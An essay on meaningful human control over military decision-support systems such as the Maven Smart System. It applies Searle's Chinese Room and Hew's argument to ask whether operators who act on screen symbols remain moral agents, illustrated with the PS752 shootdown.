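# Meaningful human control over military decision-support systems and the moral agency of operators

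## Decision-support systems and the people who use them

A military decision-support system is a computerised tool whose analyses, predictions or recommendations inform a person's decision about, for example, what to attack, whom to detain and for how long, or where to send fuel. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates these systems to the 1970s, when they ran on complex decision trees that specialists wrote by hand. Developers now train many of them on large bodies of data instead, and their outputs influence more of the decision than they used to.

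The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, commissioned the researcher Arthur Holland Michel to study military decision-support systems. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the resulting report, gives an example of how much their outputs can vary. A simple system only classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. A more advanced one reports 85% confidence that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank and a threat, and proposes long-range artillery as the best response.

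Much of the debate about these systems concerns meaningful human control, which is control sufficient for people to direct a system's use of force and be responsible for it. Accounts differ on what control is sufficient. They also differ on who counts as an operator, because the word suggests one person at a console but properly covers anyone who acts on a system's output, from a junior analyst to the commander who approves an attack.

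### Support and autonomy

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. With a decision-support system, a person still has to decide. Wood and colleagues want to keep the two distinct because an objection to one type of military AI often fails against another. For instance, the objection that no human chose the target applies to a drone that hunts for radar stations by itself, but not obviously to a program that draws up a list of targets for a colonel.

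The distinction between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons can blur in practice. Suppose an officer receives a thousand recommended strikes and approves every one. She may have examined each and found it sound, or she may have been willing to approve anything that appeared on the screen. In the second case, any wrong targets among the thousand are hit just as if the software had fired by itself, only slightly later. The log of approvals looks the same in both cases. The difference is whether she would have refused a bad recommendation, which depends on her knowledge, her time and her freedom to say no, and can't be determined from the type of system alone.

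Holland Michel's study suggests how an officer who isn't lazy might still approve a system's output without properly scrutinising it. When one system merges several analyses that different people used to carry out, the last person in the chain may be left only to approve or reject a finished plan. She then has to judge whether to trust the software rather than judge the target herself, and this becomes harder as the software takes over more steps. The ICRC calls this danger a human "rubber stamp". To prevent it, the ICRC says users should have the time and means to scrutinise an output independently, and the practical ability to disregard it.

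Engineers and lawyers describe a person's role in a system's actions as in, on or off the loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervisor stops it. With a human off the loop, no person approves or supervises the system's actions after someone activates it. Some systems can switch between these arrangements. Crews of the Patriot, an American ground-based air-defence system, can set it to wait for their approval or to engage targets automatically while they watch. The terms describe only who must act and when, so an officer who approves a thousand recommendations counts as in the loop for each one.

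### From a radar echo to an attack

Air defence on a warship is a convenient case for following one contact through a system of this kind, because the steps are old and fairly standard. Job titles vary between navies, and one person may hold several of the jobs.

The ship's radar sends out a pulse and picks up an echo 400 microseconds later. Radio waves cover about 300,000 kilometres a second and the pulse travelled out and back, so the object that reflected it is 60 kilometres away. Rain, waves and birds also return echoes, so the software discards echoes weaker than a set threshold and records the rest as detections, each with a range and a bearing. A radar operator tunes the equipment and decides how much clutter to tolerate, knowing that a stricter setting may hide a real aircraft.

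A single detection might be anything. When later sweeps produce detections close to where a moving object should be by then, the software joins them into a track, numbers it and calculates its course and speed. If the range shrinks by one kilometre every four seconds, the object is closing at 250 metres a second, or 900 kilometres an hour. Both airliners and fighters fly at that speed. At this stage, a track supervisor watches for common faults, such as two tracks on one aircraft, or a track that has jumped from one aircraft to another where their paths crossed.

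Next, an identification operator labels the track as friend, neutral, unknown or hostile, either by choosing the label or by confirming the software's suggestion. The evidence includes the code the aircraft's transponder returns when the ship interrogates it, civil flight timetables, published air routes and any reply to a radio call. From then on, the track appears on screens throughout the ship as a small coloured shape that shows its label, and most of the people who see it had no part in choosing that label.

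The next step is threat assessment. Software can rank tracks by how close they will pass and how soon. Our contact, at 250 metres a second, will be overhead in four minutes. An air-warfare officer has to judge whether whoever is flying it means harm, which the track data doesn't measure. Meanwhile, the software matches the track with a missile that can reach it and calculates the last useful moment to fire. The officer accepts or amends the proposed missile and timing, then takes a recommendation to the captain.

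The captain, or an officer acting with the captain's authority, approves the attack under the rules of engagement, a state's orders on when its forces may use force. A weapons operator at another console then fires. He may know little more than a track number and that the attack has been ordered.

At least six people have acted on the system's output by this point, and all of them are operators. Only the radar operator has worked with anything close to a raw echo, and none of them has seen an aircraft. Targeting on land is similarly divided among people in different roles. An imagery analyst confirms that the object in a satellite picture is a launcher, a targeting officer assembles the file, a lawyer advises and a commander approves.

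### Syntax, semantics and moral agency

Someone who knows no Finnish can use the letters alone to put a shopping list of *leipä* (bread), *maito* (milk) and *myrkky* (poison) in alphabetical order, but she cannot notice that the list includes poison.

Sorting the words by their letters is syntactic processing, which handles symbols by their form and by rules, without regard to what they stand for. To be alarmed by the third item, she would need the semantics of the words, the relation between them and the things they stand for. Handling symbols with an understanding of those things is processing at the level of meaning.

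The software on the warship processes measurable features rather than meaning. The ICRC observes that all decision-support systems rest on "assumptions that assign meaning to mathematically definable attributes". In its illustration, a system trained on examples classifies an object as a missile because the object's measurements resemble those of things labelled "missile" in the training data. The program detects that resemblance but lacks the labellers' knowledge of what a missile is.

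People can also follow rules by form alone. Suppose a standing instruction requires the watch to treat an unknown track as hostile if it comes within 40 kilometres, descends and does not answer the radio. A tired sailor can apply that rule correctly to a shape and three numbers without picturing an aeroplane with people in it. It is unclear how we should understand the sailor's part in what happens next.

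A moral agent is someone who can deserve praise or blame for their actions. On the standard view, which goes back to Aristotle, people deserve praise or blame only for what they do voluntarily. The act has to come from the person rather than an outside force, and the person has to know what they are doing. A nurse who injects a drug from a vial that the manufacturer mislabelled acts freely, but she does not poison the patient voluntarily, and most people would excuse her. If she skipped a check that would have exposed the mistake, she is partly responsible for her ignorance and deserves some of the blame.

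The nurse remains a moral agent in the general sense, as any competent adult does, and the doubt concerns a particular act. The same is true of military operators, though this is easy to miss in official statements. The ICRC holds that legal obligations and ethical responsibilities rest on "moral agents – human beings" and that nobody may outsource them to software. Armed forces must therefore place responsibility with a human being, but this requirement alone cannot guarantee that the person knew enough to bear it.

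### The Maven Smart System in late 2026

The best-documented decision-support system in current use is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, has pieced together how the system works from demonstrations, press reports and unpublished company documents. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* illustrates the original problem with a 2022 estimate by a satellite company's technology chief that a single analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of that company's images.

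Maven puts drone video, satellite and radar imagery, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces on a single map. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) also lists troop records and the state of supplies. In 2024, the system drew on 179 sources at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Computer-vision models search the imagery and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. A user who selects a box gets a ranked list of aircraft or other forces that could strike the object, with the time, distance and fuel involved for each.

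Decision-support systems can also recommend many targets at once. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes commanders using them to generate whole lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Analysts still review the labels that the vision models attach, and Maven's users pick the target, compare the options, order the strike and watch the result. Officers "supposedly", in Klare's word, review every target before anyone gives a strike order. Neither Klare nor CSIS reports how long a review takes or how many targets the reviewers reject. Without that information, we can't distinguish Maven's users from the officer with the thousand approvals.

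The public figures on Maven are mostly about pace. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. A US missile hit a school in Minab on the first day of the war. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, giving a figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, which averages about 340 a day. We can't infer from that average how long anyone spent on one target, since many teams work at once and staffs prepare some targets well in advance. CSIS writes that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That may be true, but the measurements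 it offers are of speed, volume and headcount.

About 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to the Pentagon official James Mazol, whom Harper also quotes. By March it was in every combatant command, the headquarters that direct US operations around the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). NATO allies also use it. On October 1 the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands it covers, and the Coast Guard included Maven in its plan of late November, according to *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) describes its move into logistics and budgeting and quotes Stanley as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten"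 older systems. Training was still catching up in early 2026, when Army instructors were working on an eight-hour standard course for operators, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*.

Language models, a more recent addition to Maven, let users ask it questions in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that they make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Until this year the model was Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic then refused to lift its contractual limits on fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon's technology chief told reporters that all of Maven had moved to other suppliers by September,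 and that its users were working with OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic objected to weapons that act without a person, while its model was already in use in a system that helps a person choose what to strike.

That line makes sense if the person's decision is real. An officer using Maven sees a yellow box, a label and a ranked list, and nothing happens until she gives the order. The Australian defence researcher Patrick Hew argued in 2016 that a commander who cannot connect such symbols to what they stand for is no longer a moral agent in that decision, even though the commander still has the authority to give the order. His argument raises the question of whether a person who gives the order with only symbols to go on is in control.

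## Must an operator understand the symbols on the screen?

Hew based his case on a thought experiment about computers by the Berkeley philosopher John Searle. In 1980 Searle asked whether a program that answers questions about a story understands the story. He was considering software from Roger Schank's group at Yale, which could process a story about a man who ordered a hamburger, found it burned and left angrily without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the software could answer that he did not, although this is not stated in the story. Some researchers concluded that the machine literally understood the story, a view Searle called strong AI. He did not object to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

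### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read. He has rules in English for handing back certain characters when others come in, and he identifies the characters only by their shape. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and the characters he hands back "answers". In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that his answers look like a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand the story, the questions or his own answers.

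Searle also answers questions in English about English stories. To someone outside the room, his English and Chinese answers are equally good, but he knows what the English words mean. In Chinese, he does everything that a computer running the program does without understanding any of the language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarizes the reasoning in three steps. If strong AI is true, some program makes anything that runs it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without understanding Chinese. Therefore strong AI is false.

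People had done work of this kind before Searle imagined it. Alan Turing wrote a chess program in English that a person could carry out by hand without knowing that the symbols were chess moves. He had also written instructions for the human "computers" who helped decipher German military messages during the Second World War, and who did not need to know what their calculations were for.

### A commander in the room

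In *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency* (2017, the open-access version of his 2016 article), Hew accepts Searle's conclusion and puts a commander in the man's place. The room becomes a command centre, such as a headquarters on land or a warship's operations room, which the commander shares with a team. A tactical display of standard military symbols replaces the Chinese cards, and the control panel replaces the slot through which the man passes his answers.

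Nobody expects a captain to consult a rulebook while a contact approaches, so Hew supposes that the commander has memorised the rules and applies them by rote, or applies them out of habit, which he thinks makes the case even stronger. His sample rule tells the commander to set a flag to "true" if a small house-shaped symbol moves inside a circle. The tired sailor's instruction about unknown tracks is a rule of the same kind.

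Unlike the man in Searle's Chinese room, who has never known Chinese, a commander has spent years learning what the symbols on her screen stand for. If she handles them by shape alone, she is failing to use an understanding she has.

Commanders have to work from symbols because of the sensors they rely on. Hew distinguishes sensors that extend the human senses from object-inferencing sensors. A video camera extends sight by measuring light and presenting it to a person as if she were standing where the camera is. With a radar, an algorithm infers from the echoes that an object exists, and the display can show only a symbol for the inferred object. Since radar reaches farther than cameras, a captain who wants early warning of an aircraft has to accept a symbolic picture.

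Software can turn a sensor that extends sight into one that produces symbols, as when a digital camera detects faces. A drone's video feed likewise extends an analyst's sight until one of Maven's vision models draws a yellow box on it. The analyst can still see the image inside the box, whereas a radar operator has no comparable image. A colleague who receives only the label and the coordinates depends on symbols as much as the captain does.

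A commander who sees only symbols can still think about what they depict. Someone reading a telegram also sees only symbols, yet may burst into tears at the news. The sensors explain why a commander has to start from symbols, but Hew needs a further reason to think that she might not think beyond them.

### From rule-following to moral agency

With some tidying, Hew's argument runs as follows:

1. Someone who only follows rules for handling symbols lacks an understanding of what the symbols stand for.
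2. To be a moral agent in a decision, a person needs that understanding.
3. A command and control system can bring a commander to handle symbols by rule alone.
4. So a command and control system can undermine a commander's moral agency.

Hew writes that a commander who processes symbols without understanding them will "lack mind". He holds that moral agency requires a mind and more besides, so anything without a mind cannot be a moral agent. He adds that anyone who disagrees should be ready to call mousetraps, thermostats and toilet-tank valves moral agents too, since they also turn inputs into outputs mindlessly.

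Hew compares his position with Aristotle's account of compulsion in *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle calls an act compulsory when its "moving principle" lies outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when a wind carries someone off. Hew reads the rulebook as the moving principle. The man moves the cards, but the explanation for which cards he moves lies in a book to which he contributed nothing. Hew does not claim that Aristotle would have agreed.

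Understanding is necessary for moral agency on this account, but not sufficient. A commander who knows exactly what her symbols stand for still fails Hew's second condition if she has no means of checking that they are true. Hew thinks nobody can yet draw up a complete set of conditions, so his method can show that a commander is not a moral agent, but not that she is one. It also doesn't determine who is responsible in her place.

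Hew also presents the argument as a criticism of the Moral Turing Test. By his account, Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed in 2000 that a robot might count as a moral agent if it behaved indistinguishably from a moral person. In 2005, Allen and two other colleagues abandoned the test as a criterion of genuine moral agency. Hew's rule-following commander would pass it because she gives the orders a conscientious officer would give, when that officer would give them, but Hew holds that she is still not a moral agent. If he is right, a military inquiry could not tell whether a commander was a moral agent from her record alone, such as a log of a thousand approvals.

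Few philosophers seem to have answered Hew directly, so most objections have to come from the long debate over Searle. Its participants were arguing about computers, so applying their points to a commander goes beyond what they claimed.

### Does a rule-follower lack understanding?

Searle had heard the most common objection, now called the systems reply, before he published. His critics agreed that the man does not understand Chinese, but argued that he is only part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system does understand. Ned Block and Daniel Dennett are among the philosophers who have made this reply. Searle answered by imagining that the man memorises everything, leaves the room and does the work in his head. The man then contains the entire system but still does not know what the characters mean.

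A military version of the reply can draw on the work of Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist who studied teams at sea. His research for *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) began with a day on the navigation bridge of a US Navy ship in 1980. In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, Hutchins argues that cognitive science mistook properties of people interacting with each other and their tools for properties of whatever is inside a person. Navigators, for example, measure the bearings of three landmarks and draw a line on the chart for each, forming a triangle around the ship's position. If the triangle is large, something has gone wrong, and the team can see this on the chart even if everyone thought their own step was sound.

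A warship's team and its machines might understand a contact in the same distributed way. One sailor has the airline timetable, another has the transponder code, and a third heard the pilot on the radio, so the captain doesn't need to know all of this herself. This point fairly corrects Hew's analogy, since the man in Searle's room has no colleagues to ask. But even if the systems reply is right, the man himself does not understand, and we blame individual people rather than the systems they belong to.

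Restrepo (2012), in *Computers, Persons, and the Chinese Room*, tells the story of a man who shoots the milkman's son. His lawyer tells the jury that the killer was the system composed of the man and the gun, and that his client, sitting there empty-handed, is a different entity. No sensible jury would accept this. Restrepo uses the story to show that the man's own understanding is what counts in Searle's room, but it applies equally well to a command centre. If the team collectively knew that a contact was an airliner but that knowledge never reached the captain, she still fired in ignorance.

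Other critics agree that nobody in a sealed room would understand Chinese. But they suggest that if the computer were in a robot with a camera and arms, its symbols would gain meaning through their connections with things. Margaret Boden, Jerry Fodor and Stevan Harnad have all endorsed versions of this robot reply, and Hew takes the term "symbol grounding" from Harnad. Searle replied that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. The man inside would not know that they came from a camera, or that the symbols he sent out were moving the robot's arms.

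A warship is already a robot of this sort, sensing with radar and acting with missiles. When everything works, a track is connected to a real aircraft whether or not anyone aboard thinks about it. That connection settles what the symbol stands for, but Hew is asking whether the commander understands it. A Finnish sign about thin ice is about thin ice even if the skater can't read it. Unlike Searle's man, the commander knows that the shapes come from a radar and that her order launches a missile, so under the robot reply she has less of an excuse than he does.

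The man in Searle's Chinese room might learn Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tim Crane thinks that if Searle went out and acted among Chinese people, he would soon realise what the symbols meant. Katherine Hayles, in the National Humanities Center's *Distributing/Disturbing the Chinese Room* (2009), suggests that even matching symbols in the room would be a first step towards finding meaning in them. Restrepo plans to argue in a second paper that the man does understand Chinese.

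These critics' point is easy to grant for a commander, who has seen aircraft and knows what a missile does to one. The first premise still holds, because it is about someone who *only* follows rules, and it is true of such a person almost by definition. But it may describe very few officers, and those only for moments at a time. The argument then depends mostly on the claim that a system can bring a commander to the point of only following rules.

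### Does a moral agent need that understanding?

Nobody seems to have made the following objection to Hew in print, though it draws on Searle's own text. The man in the room is a person who understands the English rules as well as any native speaker, knows that he is following them, and could put the cards down. In the robot version, Searle calls him "the only real locus of intentionality", meaning that he alone has thoughts that are about anything. So he does not lack a mind, and the comparison with mousetraps fails. We might well blame a man who passes cards to strangers for years without ever asking what they do with them.

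Hew's reading also fits poorly with Aristotle's text. Aristotle considers a man who throws goods overboard in a storm to save himself and his crew. Nobody would do this in calm weather, yet Aristotle treats it as closer to a voluntary act, because the principle that moves the man's limbs is in him and he has the power to act or not. By that standard, the man with the cards also acts voluntarily, even if someone else wrote his rules. The rulebook doesn't force him to move as a wind carrying him off would, because it has no effect until he follows it.

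The philosopher David Cole offers a better defence of the idea that the man in the room contributes nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he points out that Searle gives little detail about the conversation. Suppose the people outside ask "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" in Chinese. The answers will not be Searle's own, because his memories, beliefs and personality, apart from his industriousness, make no difference to them. Cole uses this to argue that a separate mind might be doing the understanding, but it also gives a test of whether an order is the commander's own. If replacing her with an officer of quite different knowledge and conscience would leave every order unchanged, she has contributed little beyond her signature.

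Hew's argument is stronger on knowledge, Aristotle's other requirement, than on compulsion. Aristotle lists what people can be ignorant of, including what they are doing and whom they are doing it to. One of his examples is a man who sets off a catapult when he only wanted to show how it worked. Searle's man is ignorant in this way. If the characters he hands out are an order to attack a village, he has chosen to move a card without choosing an attack. His freedom to refuse hardly helps, because he can't tell from the shapes which card he ought to refuse.

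According to an aside in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if Searle sat inside a giant robot and obliviously followed his instructions while it smashed much of Tokyo, he would not be guilty of homicide, because he would not be the agent committing the acts. This is close to Hew's conclusion.

However, he is innocent only because he is oblivious, and commanders rarely are. A captain knows that her order will send a missile at whatever the symbol stands for. But she may not take in that this particular symbol represents an aircraft with people aboard, or that somebody may have labelled it wrongly. The second premise is plausible if it requires that much understanding, though "lacks mind" is an exaggeration.

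An account of moral agency would be less plausible if it required clear and rational understanding, because hardly anyone who ever gave an order under fire would qualify. Heller (2023) criticises opponents of autonomous weapons for comparing machines with an imaginary soldier who perceives the world accurately, understands it rationally and is immune to negative emotions. He argues from decades of psychological research that no such person exists, and that people are especially far from this ideal in combat. Heller is responding to a different set of arguments, but his point also applies to the moral agency of operators.

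Searle's remarks about degrees of understanding suggest a solution. He understands English stories, French ones less well, German ones less still and Chinese ones not at all, and his argument needs only the Chinese case. Hew can likewise require only a little understanding. It might be enough that the commander could tell an inquiry what she thought she was firing at, why she took it for a threat and who would die if she was wrong. A frightened and biased officer can meet that standard. But the less understanding Hew requires, the harder it is to show that a command system causes anyone to fall short.

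### Can a system reduce a commander to following rules?

Hew first hypothesised that the layout of one warship's combat centre had caused its commander and team to process information syntactically. He found this extremely difficult to diagnose because nobody can directly observe another person's thoughts. He then made the narrower claim that meaning can be lost as information passes between people and machines. He concluded that commanders could handle information mindlessly, "perhaps for short durations, and unintentionally".

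Searle faced a similar difficulty. Some critics asked how he knew that other people understood Chinese, if not by their behaviour. He replied that the issue was what understanding consists in, not how we detect it. That reply is good enough for a thought experiment, but Hew is making a claim about real command centres, so he needs a way to tell the two kinds of commander apart.

A partial test of whether a commander understands the symbols comes from the psychologist Gary Klein, whose work Hew cites. When an aircraft appears hostile, experienced decision-makers try to build a plausible story about why a hostile aircraft would be there, and if they can't, they reject the idea that it is hostile. A commander who works only from shapes and rules has no such story to test. Asking her to explain the contact may therefore reveal a lack of understanding that her order does not.

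Real rules of engagement are also much harder to follow without understanding them than the rules in Searle's room. Schieman, in *LAWS and the Law*, argues that the laws of war are demanding to follow because they include many kinds of rules, their terms vary in meaning, and applying them requires reasoning about the whole situation. He is writing about machines, but an officer faces the same rules. If he is right, no drill based on colours and distances could match a lawful commander's decisions for long. An officer who relied on one would no longer be following the law, even if she followed the drill exactly. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) similarly distinguishes following rules from exercising judgment, and calls the idea that technical compliance is enough for ethical conduct false and dangerous.

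Some operators come closer to Searle's man than any commander does. A weapons operator who receives a track number and an order to fire may have no story about the contact. Remote operators are a less obvious case. In a 2010 paper, Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est argued that "cubicle warriors", who control military robots from behind a screen, cannot reasonably be responsible for what they do, partly because the screen gives them too clean a picture. Hew agrees, provided the operator has only symbols to work from and the system has suppressed their meaning. By his distinction, a drone pilot watching video of a man on a motorcycle is not in the Chinese Room, however far away she is.

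Hew treats trained habit as the clearest case of mindlessness, but a driver who brakes for a child before having time to think is also acting from habit. She would not have braked for a plastic bag. Her reflex draws on what she has learned about children and cars, and we would praise her for it. Aristotle counts acts done on the spur of the moment as voluntary, though not as chosen. He also holds people responsible for the characters they form through practice, and illustrates this with training for a contest.

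This fits a crew that has drilled for years and can respond to a display in seconds, though none of it was about air defence. Some of the judgement behind the drill may be the crew's own, and a captain who helped to write the standing orders has contributed to her rulebook, unlike the man in Searle's thought experiment. Armies that practise mission command, in which a commander sets the aim and leaves the method to subordinates, want people who already have such understanding. The Lieber Institute's *Mission Command Responsibility* describes the ideal as subordinates "who understand both what to achieve and why".

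The best answer open to Hew is that the driver can see she is reacting to a child, while the crew reacts to a symbol. A crew drilled to respond to a hostile label will respond the same way whether the label is on a fighter or an airliner, because the screen doesn't show the difference. Their habit preserves earlier judgement only as long as events resemble the training. When they don't, the captain may still be to blame for accepting a bad drill, just as Aristotle's man who throws a stone can't call it back but had the power not to throw it. But that blame is for something the captain did months earlier, and it doesn't show that she understood what she was doing when she gave the order.

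Even without a drill, a captain's mind may go blank for thirty seconds. It would be strange to say that she stops being a moral agent and then becomes one again, just as it would be strange to say this of a sleeper. This objection, too, seems to be missing from the literature on Hew, but his definitions partly answer it. He ties moral agency to responsibility for an action, and Aristotle likewise applies "voluntary" and "involuntary" to the moment of action. So the captain keeps her capacity for moral judgement, as the nurse with the mislabelled vial did, and her moral agency is in doubt only for the half-minute when she decides to fire.

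A commander who is able to understand the symbols is harder to excuse when she fails to. We blame a driver who daydreams through a red light because she could have seen it, whereas Searle's man could not have understood the Chinese however hard he tried. Most commanders are more like the driver, so it matters that Hew's condition concerns a system that *causes* a commander to process symbols without understanding them. If she had the time and training to ask what a symbol stood for and did not bother, she was negligent and deserves blame. Hew's conclusion is most convincing when perhaps no competent officer in her position could have understood what a contact was, because it was four minutes away, twenty others needed her attention and the screen showed only a shape and a label.

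## Must an operator be able to check that the symbols are true?

A captain may understand that her screen shows a hostile aircraft 60 kilometres away, but the screen may be wrong. Hew's second condition is therefore that a commander who works from a symbolic picture must be able to establish that it is true. At a minimum, she must be able to confirm that the sensor works and that her crew is using it in a way already known, with high confidence, to give correct results. If the atmosphere is unusual that day, someone should already have cleared the radar for such conditions through modelling, simulation or field trials.

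The condition also applies to the symbols an operator sends out, which must truthfully represent what will happen. A captain does not meet the condition if she presses a button marked "warning shot" that launches a missile at the target and she has no way of finding that out.

Hew doesn't claim to deduce this condition from the Chinese Room. Searle's man can't read the cards, whereas Hew imagines a commander whose display is in plain English but who has no way to check whether it is true. Someone who reads Finnish knows that *myrkky* on a bottle means poison, but can't tell from the word whether the bottle contains any.

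### Meaning, truth and careless ignorance

Hew describes the second condition as a requirement to "ground" the symbols in reality. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a formal system could have meaning that does not depend on the people who read them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, in which every entry leads only to more characters. He proposed building meaning from the bottom up, by connecting the names of categories to sensory representations of the things in them.

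Harnad's problem is about meaning, though, and a meaningful symbol can still be false. A captain who has seen hundreds of airliners has a well-grounded idea of what an airliner is, but she still needs equipment, colleagues or her own eyes to tell whether the contact on her screen is one. Hew's second condition is about this connection between a label and the particular object it is applied to.

Hew compares the condition with Aristotle's discussion of people who are to blame for their own ignorance. Aristotle notes that drunken offenders receive double penalties, because they could have stayed sober and their drunkenness caused their ignorance. People are also punished for ignorance that comes from carelessness. On Hew's reading, a commander who could validate her sensors but doesn't bother has chosen to be ignorant and is responsible for it. If the designers gave her no way to validate them,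 they have precluded her moral agency.

"Precluded" seems too strong if she knows that she can't check. If a driver sets off with a fogged-up windscreen and hits a cyclist, we call him reckless and don't doubt that he is a moral agent. A commander who relies on a radar that she knows nobody has tested when she fires takes a similar gamble and is responsible for taking it. Hew's condition fits better when she has no reason for suspicion, like the nurse with the mislabelled vial. Even then, we would excuse her only if her trust in the equipment was reasonable, which depends on how much checking we can expect of her.

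### How much checking is enough?

Nobody can check everything. Doctors rely on laboratory reports and pilots on altimeters, and most of what an officer knows about the enemy comes from other people. If moral agency required a commander to verify her radar with a second sensor, the second with a third, and so on, no commander would qualify as a moral agent.

The most thorough approach is to check each output, for example by sending a fighter to look at the contact. This can catch an error that affects only one contact, such as when the crew matches an identification signal to the wrong aircraft. But it takes time, and crews use radar largely because they can't always check contacts directly.

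Checking the instrument takes less work than checking each symbol. A crew can point the radar at something whose position they already know and compare the reading with that position. One such check covers every later reading until something changes, so it exposes constant errors well but is likely to miss an isolated one. Hew's minimum combines such a check with trust in trials that other people carried out.

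Most operators rely mainly on trust. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) defends a version of this using reliabilism, the theory that a true belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. The believer doesn't have to know why the process is reliable. We can trust a thermometer without understanding how it works, because anyone can test its readings. The theory suits decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons, since few captains could explain how their radar processes a signal.

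However, a process can be reliable under one description and unreliable under another. A type of radar may have done well in every trial while one set with a loose cable has been wrong all day. Devitt therefore says that meaningful human control requires operators to know that a system is both reliable and appropriate to the context. She quotes the conclusion of a 2018 international expert group on autonomous weapons that operators need assurance that a weapon's characteristics suit the environment where they will use it.

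An enemy can also make a reliable source unreliable without anyone noticing. In one of Devitt's examples, a soldier in a tank is aiming at a building when a normally dependable data feed warns her that civilians are walking past. The enemy has falsified the feed to stop her firing, but by coincidence civilians really are there. Her belief is true and she has good grounds for it, yet she doesn't seem to know that civilians are there. Devitt cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's explanation that she would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty.

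The coincidence saves lives in this case. But the enemy could instead have shown her an empty street while people were walking past, and she would have had equally good grounds for firing. Operators can usefully apply Nozick's test by asking whether anything on their screen would look different if the contact were an airliner.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On January 8, 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just taken off from Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq about four hours earlier, and its air defences were on heightened alert for a counterattack. The unit was a Tor-M1, a vehicle that carries its own radar and missiles. For its final report, *بررسی سانحه پرواز PS752* (2021), Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board took its account of the launch from the military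 and compared it with the flight recorders, radar data and videos.

At 04:54 the crew moved the vehicle about 100 metres and failed to realign it properly with north, so every direction on its display was then about 105 degrees out. When the operator detected the airliner at about 06:14, it was south-east of him, on a bearing of 143 degrees, and flying north-west on a course of 309 degrees. His display showed a target to the west-south-west, on a bearing of 250 degrees, flying north-east on a course of 56 degrees. Both figures are wrong by 107 degrees, which is within the final report's two-degree margin. According to the German broadcaster DW, an earlier Iranian report also gave the error as 107 degrees.

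An error of this kind rotates the whole picture without changing a target's distance, speed or height. The target still appeared to be flying towards the unit, so the track was internally consistent. On his display, the operator saw something fairly low approaching Tehran from the direction of Iraq on a night when he was expecting an American attack. That made a plausible story, which is what Klein says experienced decision-makers look for. Asking the operator to explain the contact might have shown that he understood his symbols, but it wouldn't have exposed the mistake.

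The soldier reported the target at 06:14:19, but the message never reached the coordination centre. Twenty seconds later, having received no reply, he fired, against procedure. The missile exploded near the aircraft at about 06:14:57, and the crew launched a second one twelve seconds after that. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* quotes an Iranian general as saying that the soldier mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. But by the Iranian board's timeline, he waited twice that long after making his report.

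Iran's judicial authorities later placed two units where the original had stood, one correctly aligned and one with the same error, while a Boeing 737 twice flew a similar route. Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board reports that the operators of the correctly aligned unit saw the aircraft coming from the airport, while those of the misaligned unit saw it coming from the west. The alignment error alone could therefore produce the false direction, and a comparison with one correctly aligned radar would have revealed it.

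After the move, the crew could most simply have checked the display against a landmark on a known bearing. They might also have noticed the error by watching other aircraft. *Command and Control Failures*, part of the Canadian Forensic Team's 2021 report on the disaster, lists four flights that left the same airport between the move and Flight 752's departure. Each would probably have seemed to come from the south-west, which should have alerted the crew's superiors if not the crew.

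This second check depends on whether the radar was on. Iran says the unit was on standby until 06:07, which would have left the crew less than eight minutes to watch the traffic before they fired. The Canadian team, in another chapter, *Operator Action #1*, found this hard to believe on a night of such high alert. It also noted that these vehicles don't usually need recalibrating after such a short move. But Iran had given the team too little information to settle either point.

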